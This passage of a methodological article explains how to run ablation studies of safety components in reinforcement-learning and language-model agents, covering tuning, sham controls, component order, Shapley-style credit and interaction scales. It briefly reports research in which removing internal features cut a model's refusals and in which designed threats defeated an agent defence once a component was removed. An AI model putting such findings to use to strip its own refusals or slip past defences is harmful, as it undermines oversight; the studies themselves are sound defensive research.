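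Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş mention a parallel in statistics, where some researchers judge a variable's importance by scrambling its values and reusing the old model, while others fit a new model without the variable. Scrambling can mislead because it can produce combinations of values that were absent from the data used to fit the model. People running ablations on language-model agents usually can't retrain the model, so they learn how the finished agent behaves without a safeguard, but not how it would have developed without one.

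### The reduced agent needs its own tuning

Training also depends on hyperparameters, settings that researchers choose beforehand, such as the size of each adjustment to the policy. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) note that researchers typically inherit these settings from earlier methods or tune them for the technique they are proposing. In an ablation, that usually means the reduced agent is trained with settings chosen to suit the full system.

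Invented figures for boxes delivered, with collisions equal throughout, show what can go wrong:

| | Small training steps | Large training steps |
|---|---|---|
| With the component | 36 | 31 |
| Without the component | 29 | 37 |

The researcher tunes the full system and settles on small steps. Removing the component at that setting loses 7 boxes, but removing it would gain 1 box if each agent used its own best setting. The component looked valuable because both agents were tested at a setting that suited it.

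Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, ran more than 33,000 experiments on a simulated water pump, modelled on a treatment plant in Alberta, and found reversals of this kind. They studied actor-critic agents, in which one part (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how good they are. Among other components, they varied the distribution from which the actor draws its actions. With a Gaussian (a bell curve), the program has to clip any values that fall outside the pump's limits, whereas a beta distribution only produces values within them.

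With the default of one actor update per interaction, agents using the beta distribution often needed two to three times as many steps to settle as those using the Gaussian. With ten updates, the difference largely disappeared. As the number of updates rose from 1 to 30, the beta agents earned clearly more reward and their results varied less between runs. The Gaussian agents' average reward barely changed, while the variation between runs roughly doubled under two algorithms and quadrupled under a third. Comparing the two distributions only at the default would have led to the wrong conclusion about which is better on this task. Shah and colleagues may have made a similar mistake with one algorithm, for which the beta distribution did not do better in some comparisons. They think the likely reason is that they never varied the number of actor updates for that algorithm.

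Their agents had no safety components, and the agents' actions did not affect what situation they faced next, so the ranking may not hold for a robot. They also did not compare tuning budgets directly. They wrote for engineers who can do little tuning, and measured how much the results varied between settings and between ten seeds at each setting. Those measurements are still good reason to distrust an ablation in which only the full system was tuned.

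An equal tuning budget means trying the same number of settings for each configuration, with the same number of seeds per setting, and choosing among them by the same rule. If the study measures safety, the rule has to include it. Tuning one robot for the most boxes and another for the fewest collisions would mix the effect of the component with the effect of the tuning goal. Trying ten settings with three seeds each adds 30 training runs per configuration. An engineer who plans to drop the component and leave all other settings alone can skip this tuning, because the untuned result is the one they will get.

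Moving a component into a new setting raises the same problem, even without any training. In Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's simulated gateway, two good classifiers were tested as the arbitrator with thresholds chosen for ordinary traffic. When at least 97% of the arbitrator's traffic was attacks and its benign answers could release everything, they did worse than giving the same answer every time, by several hundred decisions out of 3,000. New thresholds removed the loss, although there was still very little to gain.

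### Removing a penalty changes the scale of the reward

Switching off a reward penalty needs extra care because other settings depend on the size of the rewards. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 1 point for each box it delivers and loses 5 for each collision. To keep the numbers in a fixed range, its training program divides them all by the size of the largest possible reward or penalty. Each box then counts as 0.2 with the penalty on, but as 1 with it off. Switching off the penalty therefore removes the robot's incentive to avoid collisions and also makes its incentive to deliver boxes five times as large.

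This matters in algorithms such as Soft Actor-Critic, one of those that Shah and colleagues tested. It trains the agent towards a policy that chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(q / β),

where q is the estimated value of the action and β sets how much the agent experiments. Take β = 0.2 and compare an action worth one box with an action worth nothing. With the penalty on, the robot is e^(0.2/0.2), or about 2.7, times as likely to choose the box. With the penalty off, the ratio is e^(1/0.2), or about 148. Removing the penalty has nearly stopped the robot from experimenting, and any change in collisions may come partly from that.

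Leaving rewards unscaled doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Shah and colleagues trained the critic before each actor update until its average squared error fell below 0.001 or it had made 100 updates. Multiplying every reward by 5 multiplies squared errors by 25, so the same threshold becomes 25 times as strict. A researcher can keep the divisor at 5 in both configurations, which at least keeps the value of a box constant, and tune β and any error threshold separately for each.

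### Sham controls

A component can affect an agent in ways unrelated to its safety function. A monitor adds delay, a written safety rule adds text for the model to read, and a filter interrupts movement. In animal experiments, a sham operation repeats the surgery but leaves the organ in place, so researchers can separate the effects of losing the organ from the surgical complications that worried Flourens. A sham control for a safety component keeps its delay, length or frequency but removes its function. For a 400-word safety rule, the sham could be 400 words about office parking.

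Suppose the warehouse filter stops one action in twenty. A sham filter stops one in twenty at random, so it also stops about one in twenty dangerous actions. Comparing no filter with the sham shows the effect of the interruptions themselves, and comparing the sham with the real filter shows the value of choosing which actions to stop. If the robot has few collisions under both filters, the benefit probably comes from driving more slowly, and a speed limit would be a simpler way to get it.

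Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran two shams of this kind in the simulated gateway. One gave random answers, saying "malicious" as often as the real arbitrator did. The other shuffled the real answers among the prompts. They made 200 versions of each. On the 25,000 prompts, the real arbitrator was significantly better than all 400. On a separate set of 2,003 prompts, where the real arbitrator's AUC was just 0.56, the test could distinguish it from only 9 of the random versions and 5 of the shuffled ones. Deleting the arbitrator would still have changed 311 decisions on those prompts.

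Language-model agents allow more precise shams. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) examines how earlier tasks in a session affect an agent's safety. Some versions of the experiment keep the earlier requests but replace the agent's responses with unrelated text or leave them blank. Others keep the responses and replace the requests, and one keeps only the empty structure of the conversation. Comparing these versions can show whether the effect on safety depends on the content of the earlier tasks or whether a longer conversation is enough to produce it.

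Researchers who remove something from inside a model need sham controls too, because any removal might disturb the model. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), removing 20 selected internal features reduced a model's refusals of harmful requests from 78% to 12%, while the refusal rate was 82% after removing 20 random features. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used 25 prompts that a model had answered falsely and removed the internal direction linked to the false word. The controls removed a random direction of equal size, the direction for an unrelated word, or the direction for the correct word. None of the controls corrected any answers, so disturbance alone is unlikely to explain any corrections in the main experiment.

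A penalty can also have a sham version. The researcher records when one robot collided during training and deducts 5 points from a second robot at those same moments, whatever it is doing. If episodes have a fixed length, the second robot can't avoid the deductions by driving differently. Its rewards have a similar range and amount of noise, but it can't learn anything about shelves from the deductions.

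A researcher can switch off a component in many ways, and so could try several and report the most flattering result. *The Little Scientist* (2026), a test of which parts of a research procedure help a language-model agent discover algorithms, guards against this by registering its planned comparisons in advance. Some versions of the agent each lack one part of the procedure, and another lacks all of it. A control keeps the prompt of that last version but reduces its detailed feedback to a single number. This separates the effect of detailed feedback from the effect of having any feedback. The researchers later added twelve dated amendments to the plan without editing the original text, so readers can check which comparisons came later.

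## In what order should components be added or removed?

In the example of components A and B, nearly all the credit went to whichever one the researcher added first. Order can therefore matter a great deal, and five components can go in 120 different orders. Some of these orders are impossible because one component can't work until another is in place. Ruling them out often leaves few enough to compare.

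### What each component needs

Suppose the warehouse robot has three safety components. A monitor, M, watches the cameras and raises an alarm when the robot gets too close to an obstacle. A blocker, B, cuts the motors when it receives the alarm. A penalty, P, deducts points for collisions during training. A researcher can find the possible orders like this:

1. List what each component reads and what it triggers. M reads the cameras and triggers the alarm, B reads the alarm and triggers a stop, and P reads the collision count and triggers a deduction.
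2. Draw an arrow from each component to any component that uses its output. The result is a dependency graph, which here has a single arrow, from M to B.
3. Cross out every configuration in which a component lacks something it needs. Those that remain are the admissible configurations.
4. When stacking, add a component only after everything it depends on.
5. When removing, take out a component only after everything that depends on it.

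Step 3 eliminates two of the eight configurations, B alone and B with P. Testing them would reveal little about B except how it handles missing input from the monitor. If B takes the lack of a signal to mean that all is well, the robot behaves as if B were absent. If B treats it as an emergency, the robot never moves.

Step 5 also affects leave-one-out studies. Removing M from the full system disables B too, so the accurate label for that row is "without M and B".

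A component that depends on several others may need all of them or only one. *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies* (Algaba and van den Brink, 2019) describes both cases for games in which some players need permission from others. With two monitors and a blocker, there are five admissible configurations if the blocker needs alarms from both monitors and seven if it can use either. If two components need each other, no order works, and the simplest solution is to treat them as one.

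### Three orders and their credits

These invented figures give the robot's safe success, the share of episodes in which it delivers its load without an unsafe event:

| Configuration | Safe success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| M | 0.40 |
| P | 0.55 |
| M and P | 0.55 |
| M and B | 0.70 |
| M, B and P | 0.72 |

M changes nothing by itself because nothing responds to its alarm. B and P each help, but B has less to stop when the robot has learned to keep its distance.

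Of the six orders of three components, three put M before B:

| Order | Credit to M | Credit to B | Credit to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, B, P | 0 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| M, P, B | 0 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| P, M, B | 0 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0 | 0.213 | 0.107 |

Every row adds up to 0.32, the difference between the full system and the baseline, because each step starts where the last one ended. Leave-one-out losses need not add up to this difference. Removing P loses 0.02, removing B loses 0.17, and removing M also loses 0.17 because B stops working without it. These losses total 0.36, more than the three components contribute together, because the loss of B's protection is counted twice.

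Only P has to be present during training, so testing the six configurations with ten seeds each would take 20 training runs instead of 60, provided B stays off until the robots are finished.

### The Shapley value

The averages in the table are a version of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. Lloyd Shapley proposed the original rule in 1953, in a paper now online as *A value for n-person games* (2009). In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In an ablation, the players are components and a coalition is a configuration. For component i out of k, the formula is

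φᵢ = (1 / k!) × the sum, over all k! orders, of v(components before i, plus i) − v(components before i).

The original rule uses all six orders of M, B and P, so it needs scores for the two configurations that step 3 crossed out. Suppose B does nothing without an alarm. Then B alone scores 0.40, and B with P scores 0.55. In the three extra orders, B comes before M, so B gets nothing and M gets 0.30, 0.17 and 0.17. The average over all six orders is 0.107 for each component.

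Faigle and Kern introduced the restricted version in 1992. Algaba and van den Brink explain that it uses the same formula, but sums over only the admissible orders and divides by the number of those orders. Three of Shapley's conditions for a fair division still make sense: the credits add up to the total gain, a component that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and if an outcome is the sum of two measures, a component's credit is the sum of its credits for each. His remaining condition gives equal credit to components with interchangeable roles. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) points out that this condition can't be used here because it requires every combination of components to be possible.

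Faigle and Kern replaced it with a condition based on who arrives last. When a group produces a gain only once it is complete, each member's share is proportional to the number of admissible orders in which that member arrives last. B always arrives after M, so B gets everything the pair produces.

Whether to credit M with 0 or 0.107 depends on what the researcher wants to know. Zero is the change an engineer would see when installing M. The 0.107 comes from dividing credit between two components that are useless without each other, a kind of division that Algaba and van den Brink call the permission value. Neither number measures the effect of M breaking, which is a loss of 0.17. An engineer who uninstalled M because its credit was zero would cause that same loss.

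Another weakness of the restricted average is that adding a component that contributes nothing can change the other components' shares. In a four-player game from Algaba and van den Brink, one player's share falls from a third to a fifth when a player who contributes nothing is included. The same can happen with the robot if we add a logger, L, which counts P's deductions and has no effect on the robot. L needs P, so P must come before it, and there are now six admissible orders. B comes before P in only one of them, so B's average falls from 0.213 to 0.192 and P's rises from 0.107 to 0.128. A later rule, the hierarchical solution, avoids this by considering only the orders within each group that produces a gain, and it gives the original figures with or without the logger.

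### When one order is enough

A company that already trains its robots with P might plan to install M in March and B in June. Its order is P, M, B, so it can expect a gain of 0.17 in June. The average of 0.213 would overstate that gain because it includes an order that the company will never follow. B doesn't add 0.213 in any order. Testing only the company's own order also takes four configurations instead of six.

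An average makes more sense when the components arrive together and someone has to divide the credit among them, perhaps to decide how much to spend on maintaining each one. Letting researchers choose an order is also risky, because the company that sells B could choose M, B, P and advertise a gain of 0.30. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the order before the tests, for a reason that readers can check, such as the installation dates.

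With two more configurations, the researcher can also report the range. B adds between 0.17 and 0.30, depending on the order, and P adds between 0.02 and 0.15. If a gain of 0.17 justifies B's price, B is worth buying whatever the order. P is harder to judge, because a gain of 0.02 may not justify retraining the robot.

### When the order changes the agent

The robot with M, B and P is the same robot whatever order the researcher used to test them. But the order of training stages can change the agent. Suppose developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests and then train it again on customer-service conversations. The later training might weaken the refusals. If the developers reversed the order, the refusals might survive, but the model might become too cautious with ordinary customers. These would be different agents with the same two training stages, and v(S) can't represent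 the difference because it depends only on which components are on.

Game theorists deal with this by giving each ordered group its own value, as *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes. This makes a complete study far larger, since five components have 32 configurations but 326 ordered ones. *The extended Shapley value for generalized cooperative games under precedence constraints* combines ordered groups with dependencies, which would leave M, B and P with nine cases. Few safety teams will test every ordered configuration, but they can at least record the order in which they applied the training stages and test a swap as a separate change. They can do the same for filters in a series, where one filter may rewrite the text that the next one receives.

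The order in which experiments are run can also distort the results. Krishnamachari warns against running all baseline trials in the morning and all trials of a new method in the afternoon, because the computer's temperature or workload might change in between. A provider might also update a language model halfway through a study. Krishnamachari recommends testing every configuration under each set of conditions, such as each machine or day, and shuffling the order within each set. Stacking studies are especially vulnerable to this problem because it is natural to run the steps in sequence, so any gradual change in the equipment looks like the effect of adding components.

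### How many configurations each design needs

A full factorial design tests every configuration, and a fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen subset. An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the sum of the separate effects doesn't account for. For five components with no dependencies and ten seeds per configuration, the two designs compare with stacking and leave-one-out as follows.

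| Design | Configurations | Training runs | What it confuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking in one order | 6 | 60 | A component's effect and its place in the order |
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 60 | A useless component and one whose work another can do |
| Quarter of the full set | 8 | 80 | A component's effect and interactions between pairs of others |
| Half of the full set | 16 | 160 | The interaction of two components and that of the other three |
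| Full factorial | 32 | 320 | None of these |

In the quarter and half designs, each component is on in half of the configurations. The researcher estimates its effect as the average result with it on minus the average result with it off, so every run contributes to every estimate. For each component, the quarter design compares 40 of its 80 runs with the other 40. Leave-one-out uses 60 runs but compares only 10 with 10.

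The price is confusion between effects. Take A and B from the earlier example, where success was 50% with neither, 60% with A, 58% with B and 59% with both. Now add a component C that does nothing. A half design could test A alone, B alone, C alone and all three, which score 60, 58, 50 and 59. The estimated effect of C is

(50 + 59)/2 − (60 + 58)/2 = −4.5.

C appears to reduce success by 4.5 points, but the overlap between A and B causes this apparent effect. In the other half of the full set, which consists of the baseline and the three pairs, C appears to add 4.5 points. Both halves give the correct average effects of A and B, but only the full set correctly shows that C has zero effect. A fractional design is therefore a reasonable way to screen many components when large interactions are unlikely. Safety components often guard against the same failures, so this assumption needs some support.

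A half design can also include configurations that dependencies rule out. For M, B and P, one half contains B alone and the other contains B with P, and both configurations are inadmissible because B requires M. The researcher can instead treat M and B as one factor with three levels: neither, M only, or both. Testing each level with and without P gives exactly the six admissible configurations.

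### Adding and removing the parts of Rainbow

The best-known ablation in reinforcement learning used leave-one-out. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, started with DQN, an algorithm that learns to play Atari games from the screen, and combined six improvements from earlier research, much of it their own. They tested the combined agent on 57 games and then removed one improvement at a time. These are median scores, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human expert:

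| Improvement | What it does | Score before and after adding it | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | Corrects overestimates of how good actions are | 79% to 117% | Little change |
| Dueling network | Estimates the value of a situation separately from that of each action | 117% to 151% | No significant change |
| Prioritised replay | Reuses the most instructive past experience more often | 117% to 140% | Large drop |
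| Distributional learning | Predicts a range of returns instead of an average | 79% to 164% | Drop, late in training |
| Noisy networks | Add randomness so that the agent explores | 79% to 118% | Drop |
| Multi-step learning | Learns from several rewards at once | Not tested alone | Large drop |

The full agent scored 223%. In the table, the dueling network and prioritised replay each have a starting score of 117% because each was added to DQN with double Q-learning.

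Adding the dueling network gained 34 points and removing it lost nothing, which looks like the pattern of components A and B. That gain is uncertain, though, because the same addition raised the score only from 110% to 117% in a second test, where games began from positions taken from human play. Several of the scores also came from earlier publications with different training settings. The median hides some differences between games, since the dueling network seemed to help in games that the agent already played better than humans and to hurt in some of the others.

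Hessel and colleagues suggest that double Q-learning made little difference in Rainbow because there was little overestimation left for it to correct. Rainbow's distributional learning could only represent returns between −10 and 10, and many actual returns were above 10, so the agent underestimated them. If this explanation is right, a side effect of distributional learning was already countering the overestimation that double Q-learning is meant to correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents Rainbow as a lesson in how different improvements repair different failures, but double Q-learning seems to be an exception.

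Rainbow also contains a dependency between two components. Its prioritised replay chooses past experience by the size of the error in the predicted range of returns, and only distributional learning predicts that range. Without distributional learning, the agent has to choose by some other measure, so removing one component changes how the other works, even though each can be used alone.

In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) repeated the study by both adding each improvement to DQN and removing each one from Rainbow. They used four small control tasks with 100 runs each and five miniature Atari games with 10 runs each. They agreed with the original conclusion that combining all the improvements gives the best overall agent. Distributional learning had been one of the more valuable components in the original study, but adding it alone sometimes made DQN worse, as in the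 Acrobot task and the miniature Freeway game, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes improved the agent, as in MountainCar and Seaquest.

They also found that training the baseline, DQN, with a different error formula gave much better results on every small task, occasionally better than those of the full Rainbow. A stronger baseline leaves less room for each addition to improve results, so a component's add-one-in effect can shrink even if the component hasn't changed.

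Small tasks made this second look practical. Obando-Ceron and Castro estimate that Rainbow required about 1,425 days of computing on one graphics processor (57 games, five runs of each, five days per run), and that covers only one configuration. At the same rate, Rainbow and its six removals would take about 27 years of processor time, and all 64 configurations about 250. Testing from both ends takes 14 configurations, which is enough to show that a component's effect depends on which other components are present but leaves 50 combinations untested.

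Later studies show that we can conclude little from removing a single component. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested a newer agent on five games with four seeds and found that removing Impala, a larger network for processing images, did the most damage. But Rainbow with only Impala added scored 6.3 times human level, compared with 7.7 for the complete agent, so the components with smaller removal effects were also worth having.

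*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that reconfigures an electricity network to keep it running. The researchers tested design choices separately and then combined the best ones. In one version of the agent, undoing a single choice left performance about the same or better, so not every choice that helped on its own also helped in the combination. In another version, the combination was clearly worthwhile. It kept the network running for 8.65% of the test period on average, 2.63 percentage points more than the baseline and 1.60 more than the best single choice.

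### A dependency that the researchers had not predicted

A dependency graph may omit dependencies the researcher doesn't know about, and ablation can reveal them. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that work through a queue of tasks in repeated rounds without supervision. Their defence, LoopHarness, has five components that keep information from one round to the next. An intake check controls which tasks may enter, and a memory guard checks stored records for tampering. An arbiter accepts or rejects each round's result. A risk memory keeps a score based on evidence of attack, and a governor can restrict or stop the agent.

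Wu and colleagues built five threats, each aimed at one component, and ran 200 episodes of each threat in every configuration. The percentages below are attacks that succeeded:

| Component removed | Threat to intake check | Threat to memory guard | Threat to arbiter | Threat to risk memory | Threat to governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Intake check | 97.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
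| Memory guard | 0 | 96.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Arbiter | 0 | 0 | 97.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Risk memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97.0 | 0.5 |
| Governor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

A shorter table in the same study pairs each removal only with the threat aimed at that component. In that table, all five removals raise attack success by 96 to 97.5 points, and the components look independent. Wu and colleagues had also made a prediction about the other pairings before the experiment, but the full table contradicted it. Removing the governor also let through the threat aimed at the risk memory. Finding this required no new configurations, but testing all five removals against every threat takes 5,000 episodes, compared with 1,000 for testing each against its own threat.

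The explanation is much the same as for M and B. The risk memory only keeps the score, which the governor compares with a threshold before allowing a sensitive task. Without the governor, the score has no effect on that decision. But the governor also limits how often the agent can complete the same task, and it doesn't need the score to do so. Removing the risk memory therefore left the threat aimed at the governor at 0.5%. An arrow from the risk memory to the governor would be correct for one threat and wrong for another, so a single dependency graph may not be enough for a system that faces several threats.

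An add-one-in test alone could have been misleading here. Adding a risk memory to the baseline, without the governor, left overall attack success at 97.6%. The missing governor is enough to explain this, because the full table shows that even a memory whose score doesn't fade over time fails without it. But the version added to the baseline had a fading score, so a reader who saw only that test might have blamed the fading. Fading did matter in another experiment, with the governor on. The score eventually fell from 0.560 to 0.392, below the threshold of 0.5, and attack success rose from 0 to 97%, while a score that didn't fade kept it at 0.

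Adding up the effects of the removals also counts some protection twice, as it did for the robot. Across all five threats, the removals raise attack success by a total of 116.3 points, but the full system is only 97.5 points better than the baseline. Most of the excess comes from the threat that succeeds when either the risk memory or the governor is missing.

The contrast between 0 and 97% is sharp in large part because Wu and colleagues designed each threat to target a specific rule in the defence. They also used one seed and one assignment of language models to roles, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often attacks would succeed elsewhere. The attack table leaves out a drawback of the risk memory. When an attacker tried only to raise the score and keep it high, the full system did not finish all its tasks in any episode, while the baseline finished them in every one.

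Stacking these components would bring back the problem of order. With the other three already in place, a researcher could add the risk memory and the governor in either order. For the threat that needs both, whichever was added second would probably get credit for all 97 points.

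## What does it mean when component effects do not add up?

Order matters in stacking because one component can change the effect of another. For two components, the size of that change is their interaction:

I(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(nothing),

where v is again the measured outcome of a configuration. In the first example of A and B, it is 59 − 60 − 58 + 50 = −9 points, the amount by which the full system's gain fell short of the sum of the separate gains. It is also the difference between what A adds with B on (1 point) and with B off (10 points). With two components, the interaction is therefore exactly the gap between what an add-one-in study and a leave-one-out study find.

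Biochemists make the same calculation for pairs of mutations and call the result epistasis. Jaeger, Fitzgerald and Harms (2026), in *Epistasis*, argue that it is best understood as a residual, the part of the data that a model fails to fit. Here the model is simple addition. A large interaction shows that the two effects do not combine by addition, but not how they do combine.

With three components, the three-way interaction is the interaction of A and B with C on, minus their interaction with C off. Written out in full, it is

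v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(nothing).

In the example of the warehouse robot with monitor M, blocker B and penalty P, we again assume that B does nothing without an alarm. Without P, the interaction of M and B is 0.70 − 0.40 − 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.30. With P, it is 0.72 − 0.55 − 0.55 + 0.55 = 0.17. The three-way interaction is 0.17 − 0.30 = −0.13, which is negative because P leaves less for M and B to correct.

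*The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) points out that a three-way interaction can exist even when every pair has none. Suppose M and B communicate through a radio link that engineers can also switch off. Safe success is 0.40 with none, one or two of the three parts, and 0.70 with all three. Every pairwise interaction is zero, so a researcher who tested every configuration except the full one could conclude that the parts were useless.

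Poelwijk and colleagues also distinguish between interactions measured from a single starting point and interactions averaged over all the backgrounds. For M and B, the starting-point figure is 0.30 and the average is 0.235. Either is legitimate, but researchers who report only one should specify which it is.

### Four patterns, and more than one cause for each

These invented figures are percentages of episodes that end in safe success:

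| Pattern | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Sum predicts | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 50 | 60 | 60 | 62 | 70 | −8 |
| Mutual support | 36 | 54 | 54 | 81 | 72 | +9 |
| Reversal of sign | 50 | 55 | 44 | 64 | 49 | +15 |
| Strict dependency | 40 | 40 | 40 | 70 | 40 | +30 |

Two components can have a combined effect smaller than the sum of their separate effects because they overlap, as when a filter and a penalty prevent the same crashes. This can also happen when the components catch entirely different problems. For example, a fraud monitor and a typing-error monitor might send alarms to the same employee. If she has time for only so many alarms a day, each monitor is less useful when the other is running.

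The mutual support figures come from a robot that must cross two busy aisles, with a 60% chance of crossing each safely. Component A raises that chance to 90% in one aisle, and component B does the same in the other. The chance of crossing both safely is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% with neither component, 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% with one, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% with both. A and B exchange no signals and act on different hazards, yet their interaction is +9 points. A monitor that directly improves a reviewer's work by sorting her queue to show the riskiest payments first could produce the same numbers.

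In the third row, A is an employee who answers the agent's questions and B is a written rule to stop and ask when unsure. With nobody to answer, the rule leaves tasks unfinished and costs 6 points. Once the employee is there, the same rule adds 9. (The original A and B combined overlap with a reversal of sign for B.)

The last row is M and B again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar case in coding agents, where a retrieval component helps only if a summariser compresses what it finds. Here too, the pattern can arise even if neither component depends on the other. Suppose the robot notices obstacles 1 metre away and needs 1.3 metres to stop. Better brakes cut that distance by 0.2 metres, and a lower top speed cuts it by another 0.2. Either change alone leaves it at 1.1 metres, so the robot still crashes, but both together bring it down to 0.9. The brakes work without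 the speed limit, and the two effects on stopping distance add up. The interaction appears because a crash depends on whether the stopping distance exceeds 1 metre.

Jaeger and colleagues show the same thing with a simulated protein that switches a gene on. In their example, three mutations change the protein's sensitivity and its maximum output, and no mutation alters another's effect on either property. Passing those changes through a curved response produces pairwise and three-way interactions in the measured output. Because one can calculate the interactions from the underlying changes but not the reverse, they recommend modelling the underlying quantities. For the robot, that means recording stopping distances as well as crashes. Replaying the same episodes under each configuration can also help to distinguish between explanations. If A and B rescue the same episodes, they probably prevent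 the same failures, whereas monitors competing for an employee's attention would mostly rescue different episodes.

### The same results on different scales

Suppose an agent commits a violation in 20% of episodes. Using either of two safety components alone reduces this to 10%, and using both reduces it to 5%.

| What the researcher compares | Calculation | Value if there is no interaction | Result |
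|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rates, by subtraction | 5 − 10 − 10 + 20 | 0 | +5 |
| Violation rates, by division | (5 × 20) / (10 × 10) | 1 | 1 |
| Odds of a violation, by division | (1/19 × 1/4) / (1/9 × 1/9) | 1 | 1.07 |
| Violation-free rates, by division | (95 × 80) / (90 × 90) | 1 | 0.94 |

Measured in percentage points, the components seem to overlap. Each prevents 10 points of violations alone, but together they prevent 15 instead of 20. (Because the outcome is a violation rate, a positive interaction here means less protection than the sum predicts.) Measured in ratios, there is no interaction, because each component halves the violation rate with or without the other. But the ratios do show an interaction if the researcher counts episodes without a violation instead.

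The sign of an interaction can also depend on whether effects are compared by subtraction or division. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) shows this with lung cancer risks from a study of smoking and asbestos. The risk was 0.11% with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.50% with both. Subtraction gives an interaction of +2.99 percentage points, because the risk with both exposures was far higher than adding their separate effects would predict. But that risk was only 0.78 times what multiplying their separate risk ratios would predict, so the interaction is negative when measured by division.

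VanderWeele and Knol add that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of these two scales. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, make the same point about medical trials that combine two treatments. If readers are told only that two safety components interact, they therefore learn little more than that both have some effect.

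Some interactions survive a change of scale. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, restate Geoff Loftus's 1978 result that stretching or squeezing a scale, without changing which scores are higher, can remove any interaction except a crossover, where a component raises the outcome in one background and lowers it in another. The written rule about asking questions is an example, since its effects of −6 and +9 keep their opposite signs on any such scale. A suitable scale would remove both the overlap and the mutual support in the table of patterns. The strict dependency survives only because three of its scores are exactly equal. If each component alone had added a tenth of a point, stretching the scale enough could make the effects add up.

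Stretching a scale can be reasonable, as Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate with a 100-kilometre car journey. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The two increases are the same size in speed but not in time saved, and neither unit is more natural than the other.

### Floors and ceilings

Component effects measured in percentages may not add up because a percentage can't go below 0 or above 100. If A and B each raise success from 90% to 98%, adding the two gains gives 106%. Even if the full system succeeded every time, the interaction would be 100 − 98 − 98 + 90 = −6, so the researcher will find at least 6 points of apparent overlap whatever the components do. Violation rates have the same problem at zero.

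Adding effects in log-odds avoids impossible predictions, such as a success rate above 100%. The odds of an outcome with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding 0.405 to the log-odds raises success from 50% to 60%, but only from 90% to 93.1%, or from 99% to 99.3%. For the two components that each reach 98%, adding their effects in log-odds predicts 99.6%.

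If A alone leaves no violations in 200 episodes, B can't lower the count any further, so the test can't show whether B adds protection when A is present. No change of scale can fix this, and log-odds add a problem because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Analysts often add half an event to each count to get around that, but the size of the interaction then depends partly on this adjustment. Harder test episodes, or many more of them, are a better remedy.

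Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that the scale can matter in the middle of the range as well as at the floor and ceiling. In a standard model of how people make quick choices, a slowdown from 300 to 350 milliseconds reflects a much larger loss of mental efficiency than one from 600 to 650. A researcher who found equal slowdowns in two groups could wrongly conclude that both had lost the same amount of efficiency.

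### Choosing a scale before seeing the results

The decision at hand often determines whether to compare effects by subtraction or division. A company that runs 10,000 episodes a month at a 20% violation rate has 2,000 violations. Component B prevents 1,000 of them if A is off and 500 if A is on, so installing A first halves what the company should pay for B. Dividing the violation counts hides this change because B halves violations in both cases, but subtracting them shows it. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction* (Thompson et al., 2023) reports that the widely used STROBE guidelines for medical studies describe a consensus for using absolute risks in public health and clinical decisions, for much the same reason.

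Division suits questions about safeguards in series better than subtraction does. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, argues for it when one factor creates a vulnerable group and another acts later on that group. A filter behind a monitor is similar, because it receives only what the monitor missed. If the two layers miss cases independently, the ratio should be 1, as it is when 20% of cases get through with neither layer, 10% with either one alone and 5% with both. If 8% got through with both, the ratio would be 1.6, which suggests that the layers tend to miss the same cases. Subtraction gives +5 and +8 for these two systems, so even the independent layers would seem to overlap.

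Ratios may also carry over better from a test to ordinary use. Safety tests are full of hazards, so a 20% violation rate in testing might correspond to 1% in ordinary use. If a component lowers the test rate from 20% to 5%, the same 15-point drop is impossible from 1%, while the same ratio gives a plausible 0.25%. Some evidence from medicine supports this. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 125 sets of trials in which effects varied detectably between trials in 47% of the sets when measured as differences, and in 35% when measured as odds ratios. They caution that variation may simply be easier to detect when effects are measured as differences. An agent might also face different kinds of hazard in ordinary use than in testing.

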